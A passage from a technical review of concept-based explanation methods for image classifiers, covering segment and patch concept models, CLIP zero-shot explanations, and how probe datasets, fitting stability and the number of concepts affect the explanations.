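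The segments account for only a small part of the improvement over ordinary training. When the same model received the whole image as a single segment, its worst-group accuracy was 68.7%, compared with 71.3% for the full model in that experiment. Both figures varied by more than a percentage point between runs. Averaging the segments without learned attention gave 66.5%, so dividing the image helped only when the model also learned to weight the segments.

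In another test on 1,000 images, the researchers joined all the retained segments into one picture and masked the rest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%. The joined picture contains the same parts of the photograph as the separate segments, so this gain can't come from removing background. Processing the segments separately may lose information about how they fit together.

### Finding the bird and naming the evidence

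Eisenberg and colleagues tested localisation on the CUB dataset, in which birds' body parts are labelled. SEG-MIL-CBM scored 56.0%, far above the 4.4% for random pixels, but ranking the same segments by CLIP's scores gave 55.9%. The localisation therefore comes almost entirely from the models that prepare the segments.

A better test of the classifier is whether its most important segments affect its predictions. The researchers ranked the segments in each of 3,000 bird images, then either kept only the top-ranked segment or removed the top five by setting their vectors to zero. They recalculated the attention weights each time.

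| Ranking | Prediction unchanged with only the first segment | Prediction changed without the first five |
|---|---|---|
| SEG-MIL-CBM contribution | 90.5% | 22.2% |
| attention alone | 90.5% | 22.2% |
| CLIP score | 84.9% | 17.6% |
| segment area | 84.8% | 18.3% |
| random | 68.2% | 6.9% |

The contributions identified influential segments, but attention alone did so equally well, so the test provides no support for the concept scores. The segments were also highly redundant. A single random segment alone preserved two thirds of the predictions, and removing the five most important segments left 78% unchanged. A list of the top segments may therefore describe one of several sets of evidence that would each be sufficient for the prediction.

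The evidence for the concept names is weaker. Eisenberg and colleagues matched the model's concepts to the attributes that people had recorded for each bird, then checked how highly the true attributes ranked. Ranking by the concepts' contributions gave a mean average precision of 18.4%, against 11.2% for random scores. A simpler ranking, which used attention to weight the names attached to the segments, reached 17.1% and was more accurate among the top five attributes, at 29.9% against 26.3% for the contributions.

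On Waterbirds, training without the loss that ties the scores to CLIP's names had no clear effect on accuracy. Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that a dimension called "webbed feet" represents webbed feet. The explanations can also be long, and limiting the bird classifier to about five concepts overall reduced its accuracy almost to chance.

### CFM: a few concepts for each patch

SEG-MIL-CBM can fail if the detector misses an object or merges it with the background. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the detection step by using a sparse autoencoder to find concepts in every patch of CLIP's vision transformer.

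A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector from a few entries in a large dictionary. An encoder calculates how strongly each dictionary entry is present and sets most of these values to zero. A decoder then multiplies the remaining entries by their strengths and adds them up:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the vector of concept *i*, $z_i$ is its strength and *b* is a constant. Training makes $\hat x$ as close as possible to the original vector *x*. Suppose the dictionary contains "fur" (1, 0), "grass" (0, 1) and "stripes" (0.6, 0.8), with *b* = 0. The patch (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times "fur" plus 1.6 times "grass", and also 2 times "stripes". A limit of one concept per patch would select "stripes". As in CRAFT, the same activations can have several descriptions. Sparsity helps choose between them, but a description being shorter does not prove that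 the network uses it.

CFM's dictionary has 8,192 concepts, of which about 12 are active in an average patch. Wittenmayer and colleagues trained it on roughly two billion unlabeled patches. They also required small sets of concepts at the start of the dictionary to reconstruct the patches on their own, so these concepts tend to be general and later ones add detail. The method treats an earlier concept as the parent of a more specific one if the earlier concept is nearly always active in the patches where the specific one is active.

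To name a concept, the method finds the word or phrase whose CLIP vector is most similar to the concept's vector. Specific concepts encode only additional detail, so the method first adds their parents' vectors to theirs. Without this correction, it named a concept for baked potatoes "Inspiron", a brand of laptop.

A smoothing step first averages the vectors of patches that are similar according to DINO, another vision model. Each smoothed patch therefore contains information from elsewhere in the image, beyond what self-attention has already mixed in. A concept map shows where a concept is active, which may not be where the evidence for it came from.

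### How well the patch concepts localise

Wittenmayer and colleagues compared the concept maps with human outlines in two datasets, PartImageNet and COCO-Stuff. To measure locality, they selected the concept with the highest IoU for each outlined region in each image. To measure consistency, they used the same concept for a given label in all images.

| Version | Locality, PartImageNet | Locality, COCO-Stuff | Consistency, PartImageNet | Consistency, COCO-Stuff |
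|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| CFM trained on ImageNet | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| without smoothing | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| with a different sparsity penalty | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The last two versions were also trained on ImageNet. The large gap between locality and consistency suggests that the concept that best fits a wheel in one image is often not the best fit in another. However, part of the gap arises because consistency also includes images where the concept is active but the labelled part is absent, and these count as zero.

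Locality is easy to overrate because the human outline determines which of the many concepts are used. The version with a different sparsity penalty had the highest locality and almost no consistency, so a high locality score doesn't show that any single concept reliably represents a part. Smoothing improved consistency and had little effect on locality, but it made the maps less pure, meaning that a concept's activity was spread over more labelled regions.

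CFM still did better than two earlier methods with concept maps on these measures. It also did better on the C²-Score from *FaCT* (2025), which measures consistency without human outlines, scoring 0.47 while both earlier methods scored about 0.30.

In a study of about 900 concepts, people rated more than half as mostly or completely consistent. They saw only the five images with the strongest activations for each concept. The raters of Network Dissection's labels also saw only the strongest activations.

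### How much of a prediction the concepts cover

Wittenmayer and colleagues calculate each concept's maximum and mean strength over the 196 patches and train a linear classifier on these numbers. The class score is therefore exactly the sum of the concept contributions plus a constant. The contribution from a concept's maximum comes from one patch, while the contribution from its mean can be divided among all the patches where the concept is active.

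An exact sum can still have too many terms to be useful. Wittenmayer and colleagues report that the top concepts account for a large share of the evidence for a prediction, but they support this with example images and give no average. Twelve concepts per patch can add up to hundreds per image, and for classification they removed the cut-off that normally limits the number of active concepts, so a patch can contribute more than 12. A curve showing how many concepts are needed to cover 50%, 80% or 95% of the score would show whether the sum is short enough to be useful.

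The dictionary also misses some of what is in CLIP's patches, explaining about 73% of their variance in training. What it misses can't affect the classifier, which uses only the concepts, but it limits how fully CFM explains CLIP itself. CFM was about as accurate as a linear classifier on CLIP's features, with 78.9% versus 80.2% on ImageNet and 55.4% versus 55.1% on the scene collection Places365.

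Changing the concepts provides more direct evidence that they matter. In one experiment, CFM was connected to a language model that writes captions, and concepts were suppressed to remove an object from the caption. This removed 78.0% of the cats mentioned in the original captions, compared with 18.6% for a baseline that used CLIP's vector for the object's name. For forks, it removed only 24%, compared with 61.9% for the baseline. Averaged over all images, CFM's advantage was 5 percentage points.

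### Concepts in CLIP's own predictions

CLIP can also classify images without a trained classifier head, by choosing the class name whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, divide this similarity into named concepts with a method called EZPC. They multiply both the image vector *v* and the class vector *t* by a matrix *A*, whose columns start as CLIP's vectors for phrases such as "has feathers". The new class score is

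$$(vA)\cdot(tA)=\sum_j (vA)_j\,(tA)_j$$

Each term is the contribution of one concept. Training adjusts *A* to reproduce CLIP's predictions while keeping its columns close to the original phrases. Giving more weight to matching CLIP's predictions improved accuracy, but unrelated concepts then appeared in the explanations.

As with SEG-MIL-CBM, the sum is exact for the new classifier, but that classifier only approximates the original. On ImageNet-100, its combined accuracy on familiar and new classes was 68.2%, close to CLIP's 69.3%. On the full ImageNet, it was 48.1%, compared with CLIP's 53.0%, so the explanation is sometimes for a prediction that CLIP would not have made.

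A concept can also rank highly because it suits the class name, even if the concept isn't visible in the image. For a photograph of the sea, the top concepts included a hammock. To test whether concepts correspond to regions, Ozdemir and colleagues applied the same matrix to CLIP's features at each position and compared the resulting maps with outlines of indigo buntings, which are blue birds.

| Measure | "A blue-gray body" | "A red face" |
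|---|---|---|
| strongest point lies on the bird | 96.7% | 1.7% |
| IoU of the strongest 10% of the map | 0.42 | 0.02 |

This test covers only one species, one concept that fits it and one that doesn't. The outlines cover the whole bird, so a map for "blue-gray body" would score well even if it simply marked the bird. Testing "black beak" against an outline of the beak, or "green leaves" against the background, would show whether the maps distinguish between concepts in the same photograph. The maps are also calculated separately from EZPC's class score, which comes from a single vector for the whole image, so even an accurate map doesn't show how much each region contributed to the score.

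## The probe-dataset study: changing the labelled images and the number of concepts

An explanation in named concepts depends on both the network and the images that people have labelled with those concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) kept a network fixed and changed the labelled images. They also measured how easily a model can learn the concepts and how many concepts people can handle. Their study covers Network Dissection, TCAV, concept bottleneck models and Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), which writes a prediction as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a remainder.

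### One network, two sets of labelled images

The network was a ResNet-18 that recognises 365 types of scene. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained it once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets are parts of Broden.

They started with a simple baseline that uses only the human labels. If $y_c$ is 1 when concept *c* is in the image and 0 otherwise, a logistic regression estimates the probability that the network predicts a given scene as

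$$\hat p=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_c w_c\,y_c\Big)$$

The fit penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The concepts with the largest remaining weights form the explanation.

| Predicted scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
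| cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |

For "bedroom", the two explanations share only the bed.

Network Dissection was also sensitive to the dataset. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* reports that, of 123 channels that received a label from both datasets, 60 received very different ones (69 according to its supplement). Channel 239, for example, was labelled a pool table detector on ADE20k and a horse detector on Pascal. The supplement reports that only 7 of the 69 channels passed the 0.04 cut-off for both labels on the same dataset, which suggests that few of the changes came from channels that respond to both things.

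That check misses some cases because the datasets have different words for the same objects. ADE20k has "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train" where Pascal has "bus", "airplane" and "train". Eighteen of the 69 channels got one of these three labels from Pascal, and all 18 have an IoU of 0.0 for the same word on ADE20k, probably because ADE20k doesn't have that label. The zeros therefore don't show that the channels don't respond to buses, planes and trains in ADE20k images.

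For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors of 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both datasets. The vectors detected their concepts well, with a mean AUC of 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. (AUC is the chance that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it.) But the cosine similarity between a concept's ADE20k and Pascal vectors averaged only about 0.09, and the highest value, for "ceiling", was 0.27. Two random vectors with 512 weights, as in this layer, usually have a similarity between −0.09 and 0.09. Very different vectors can still pick out the same images, so it would also be useful to test the ADE20k vectors on Pascal images and vice versa.

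### Why the explanation of "bedroom" changes

Explanations change with the probe dataset partly because datasets label different concepts, and an explanation can't include a concept that nobody labelled. They also change because different things appear together in each dataset. In Pascal, images of bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room, while ADE20k shows whole bedrooms.

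Suppose a network predicts "bedroom" for 20 of the 100 images in each of two sets. The table shows how many images contain a lamp or a dog.

| | Whole rooms | Close-ups of beds |
|---|---|---|
| lamp, "bedroom" predicted | 18 | 2 |
| lamp, another scene predicted | 8 | 8 |
| dog, "bedroom" predicted | 0 | 10 |
| dog, another scene predicted | 0 | 10 |

In the first set, the network predicts "bedroom" for 69% of the images with lamps, so a lamp is strong evidence for the prediction. In the second set, it predicts "bedroom" for 20% of the images with lamps, the same share as for all images, so a lamp is no evidence. But it predicts "bedroom" for 50% of the images with dogs in that set. A regression would therefore choose the lamp in the first set and the dog in the second, even if the network looked only for beds. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images, which may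 be why the explanation of cornfields based on Pascal includes a dog.

Probe images can also differ from the network's training images. To measure the effect of this, Ramaswamy and colleagues reset the network's last layer and retrained it on the probe images to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of them on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. For a bird classifier probed with CUB test images, which resemble its training images, the figure was 89.3%. Ramaswamy and colleagues call these figures upper bounds on how much of a network a probe dataset can explain. But the original last layer would match 100% of the predictions on any images, so the figures measure how much of its behaviour can be relearned from a limited sample. Pascal has only 28 images per scene class on average, and ADE20k has 54, so the figures may depend on the number of images as well as their content.

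An extreme mismatch between the probe dataset and the classifier's task gives absurd labels. When *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* probed a bird classifier with ADE20k, the best-matching concepts for its strongest activations included "pool table" (IoU 0.33) and "car" (IoU 0.22), neither of which helps tell birds apart.

### Repeating the extraction on the same images

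Some disagreement could come from the fitting procedure. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) measured this by fitting each concept vector 15 times with different starting conditions. Their stability score multiplies the mean F1 for separating the concept from the other concepts by the mean cosine similarity between the 15 vectors, so a vector that is the same in every fit still scores badly if it doesn't detect the concept.

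The study compared three kinds of vector. One has a weight for every channel at every position, as in TCAV. The other two use averaged activations. Averaging over positions leaves one weight per channel, and averaging over channels leaves one weight per position. The scores are from the best layer of each of six CNNs.

| Network | One weight per channel | One weight per position | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
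| YOLOv5 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| SSD | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| EfficientNet | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.82 |

Vectors with one weight per channel were the most stable in every network. Averaging over channels discards the difference between a fur detector and a wheel detector, and the resulting vectors separated concepts poorly. The full vectors separated concepts well but varied more between runs, possibly because they had many weights and few training images. The best layer depended on the network, and shallow layers were usually less stable.

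Mikriukov and colleagues tested 20, 40, 60 and 80 training images per concept. More images helped, but 80 was usually only slightly better than 40 or 60. They recommend at least 40 to 60 in their discussion and at least 60 in their conclusion. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) report in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of a TCAV vector falls roughly as 1/*N* with the number *N* of random images, so halving the typical deviation takes four times as many.

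The team also checked whether small changes to an image affect a concept's measured influence on the prediction. They averaged the gradients over 50 noisy copies of each image and compared the result with the ordinary gradient. In every layer of ResNet-50 and YOLOv5, the sign of the influence stayed the same in at least 90% of cases. The size of the influence changed by up to 31% in ResNet-50's first tested layer, but by less than 1% in the last.

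A concept vector can be stable across runs and still depend on the probe dataset. Each run used 80 of the same 100 images per concept, so any two runs shared at least 60. In most layers, the vectors with one weight per channel had a similarity above 0.9 between runs, compared with 0.09 between ADE20k and Pascal. The two comparisons used different networks and concepts, but the gap suggests that the choice of dataset matters much more than the starting conditions. Adding more Pascal images would make the estimate of the Pascal vector more precise, but that vector could still differ from the ADE20k one.

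### Matching the data and allowing for uncertainty

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. This makes sense for describing the network's normal behaviour, but matched images also preserve coincidences in the training data. If every bedroom image in both datasets contains a bed and a lamp, the explanation can't separate the lamp's effect on the prediction from the bed's.

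There is some evidence that matching helps. In a study with 100 participants, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* compared two sets of explanations of the bird classifier, one built from ADE20k and the other from bird photographs labelled by a segmentation model. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the concepts' relevance to the task at 1.51 for ADE20k and 4.30 for the bird photographs. However, the second set also used a list of concepts chosen for birds, so the difference in relevance can't be attributed to the images alone. Ratings of how well the concepts matched the activated regions hardly differed, at 3.17 for ADE20k and 3.32 for the bird photographs.

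Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, kept the mismatched datasets and changed the estimate. Their method, U-ACE, gives less importance to concepts that are rare in the probe images or that the network encodes poorly. In a simplified model, the importance of concept *k* is

$$v_k=\frac{u_k\cdot w}{u_k\cdot u_k+\lambda\sigma_k^2}$$

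where $u_k$ is the concept's average vector, $w$ contains the weights that produce the output, $\sigma_k$ is the uncertainty about the concept's vector and λ sets the strength of the correction. If both dot products and λ are 1, a concept with no uncertainty has an importance of 1, while one with $\sigma_k^2=4$ has an importance of 0.2.

The team repeated the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal for 50 scene classes, using a ResNet-18 trained on the same 365 scenes. They ranked the concepts by importance on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far the important ones moved between datasets. The average change was 0.41 for TCAV and 0.19 for U-ACE. If two rankings were unrelated, concepts would move by about 0.33 on average, and those at the very top of one ranking would move by up to 0.5. TCAV's rankings from the two datasets therefore had little in common.

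A regression on the human labels also changed by 0.41. Errors in recognising the concepts can't explain that change, because people had labelled them. Piratla and colleagues nevertheless treat this regression as the closest thing to the truth when they judge accuracy. Agreement between datasets doesn't prove accuracy either, since a method could achieve it by ignoring the images. A better test would fit explanations on each dataset and compare how well they predict the network's output on new, labelled images from the network's training distribution.

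### Masks from segmentation models

Matching the probe data to the network's training data is difficult because few datasets have concept labels. Segmentation models could now supply them. *SAM 3* (2025), a model from Meta, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask for every matching object in an image. Its training data include four million different concept labels, compared with about 1,200 in Broden. A researcher could use such a model to label part of the network's own training set instead of using a separate probe dataset.

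Automatic and human masks can give similar scores but different explanations. On ADE20k, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* compared human masks with those of CAT-Seg, an earlier segmentation model. For the strongest activations of a scene classifier, the mean IoU was 0.070 with human masks and 0.079 with automatic ones, but only 56% of the concepts in the explanations were the same. Some differences were mistakes, such as CAT-Seg labelling vertical tanks as arcade machines. Others were in wording or detail, such as "CD player" and "video player" for the same channel.

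An accurate outline can also have the wrong label. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, tested this with 2,146 edited images. In one, a teddy bear sits in a snowy landscape, and SAM 3 confidently outlines it when prompted with "polar bear". The table shows how often SAM 3 accepted such misleading prompts, alone and with GPT-5.5 checking the results.

| What the edit changed | SAM 3 | SAM 3 with checking |
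|---|---|---|
| surface pattern | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| surroundings | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| material | 66.3% | 29.2% |
| all edits | 21.2% | 13.5% |

Nearly all of SAM 3's false masks overlapped the edited object. One of the material edits turns a dove into a crystal sculpture, with "living dove" as the false prompt. This kind of error matters less for a probe dataset whose label is simply "dove". Ordinary photographs should also cause fewer errors than images designed to mislead.

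Errors caused by an object's surroundings are more worrying because they are systematic. If a segmentation model labels white toys in snow as polar bears, a concept vector fitted to its masks will partly encode snow. Testing the vector on masks from the same model would then count this mistake as correct. A sample of human-checked masks, including objects in unusual places, would help to expose it.

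### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network recognises the bed first and uses it to recognise the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is implausible if beds are harder to learn than bedrooms. To compare the two, they trained linear classifiers for the concepts on features from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18.

They measured learnability by average precision, which summarises how many of the images that a classifier ranks highly really contain the concept. Precision depends on how common the concept is, so they calculated it as if every concept were as common as a class. If a classifier finds a share *t* of the images with a concept and wrongly marks a share *f* of the others, its precision at base rate *b* is

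$$\frac{tb}{tb+f(1-b)}$$

With a true-positive rate of *t* = 0.8 and a false-positive rate of *f* = 0.05, precision is 64% when one image in ten has the concept but only 4% when one in 365 does. Low scores are therefore expected, and comparing concepts with classes is more informative than the scores themselves.

| | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, 365 scene classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
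| CUB concepts, 200 bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

The study also looked at the five most important concepts, according to IBD, for each of ten random scenes. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five concepts were harder to learn, with scores from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door".

The comparison puts the concepts at a disadvantage because the scene network was trained to recognise the classes, whereas each concept got only a linear classifier on existing features, sometimes with little more than ten positive examples. Taking those features from a scene network made no significant difference, but the amount of training still differed.

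A network can also recognise a class more reliably than any of the concepts it uses to do so. Suppose every bathroom has a toilet, a shower and a bathtub, and the network detects each of them 60% of the time, independently of the others. It will detect at least one in 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% of bathrooms. So a concept that is harder to learn than its class is a reason to suspect the explanation, but doesn't prove it wrong.

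Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, but they did not test whether this improves explanations. A milder remedy would be to report how well each concept is learned. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) show why this is needed. They compared bottleneck models for birds whose concept scores came either from CLIP or from a predictor trained on human labels. CLIP's scores had a mean average precision of 16%, against 61% for the trained predictor. Yet one classifier of each kind reached almost the same accuracy (69.7% and 69.6%). Both used about 12 to 14 of the 312 concepts per image, but only 20% of the active concepts were correct with CLIP, compared with 53% with the trained predictor.

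### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants given concept explanations saw a photograph and 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and marked each concept as present or absent. The interface used their answers to calculate scores for four classes, and the participants then guessed which class the network had predicted. Another group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

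| Explanation | Concepts found, of those present | Median time per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, accuracy is the share of images for which the participant's answers gave the network's class the highest score. Perfect answers would have given 100%, because the researchers chose images for which the correct concepts led to the right class. People missed more concepts and took longer as the list grew, but accuracy hardly changed. Concepts had only a small advantage over example images, which took less time.

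Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how many of the network's predictions each explained correctly. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%), while only 6% chose 64. The recommended limit of 32 is based mainly on these preferences, since nobody had to use 64 concepts in the prediction task. A developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list than these participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

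The limit also applies to the concepts in one explanation, not to the whole vocabulary. Network Dissection searches more than a thousand concepts but shows one label per channel. Canizales and colleagues apply the limit to each explanation and report that most of their explanations have eight concepts or fewer, although they did not test that number on people.

The concepts in a list need to be correct as well as few. Panousis and Marcos showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 images and asked whether the model had classified each image correctly. Across models, average trust correlated strongly (0.94) with the share of active concepts that were correct, but only moderately with how few concepts were active. It correlated slightly more strongly (0.97) with their Clarity score, which combines the number of active concepts, their correctness and the model's accuracy.

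Limiting the number of concepts could also leave out part of what the network does. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) reports that how much is left out depends on the method. With CRAFT and several other discovery methods, adding concepts barely improved faithfulness to the network or even reduced it. With MCD and HU-MCD, faithfulness improved as concepts were added and then levelled off, so for these two methods one can look for the point where more concepts add little and check whether the list is still short enough to read.
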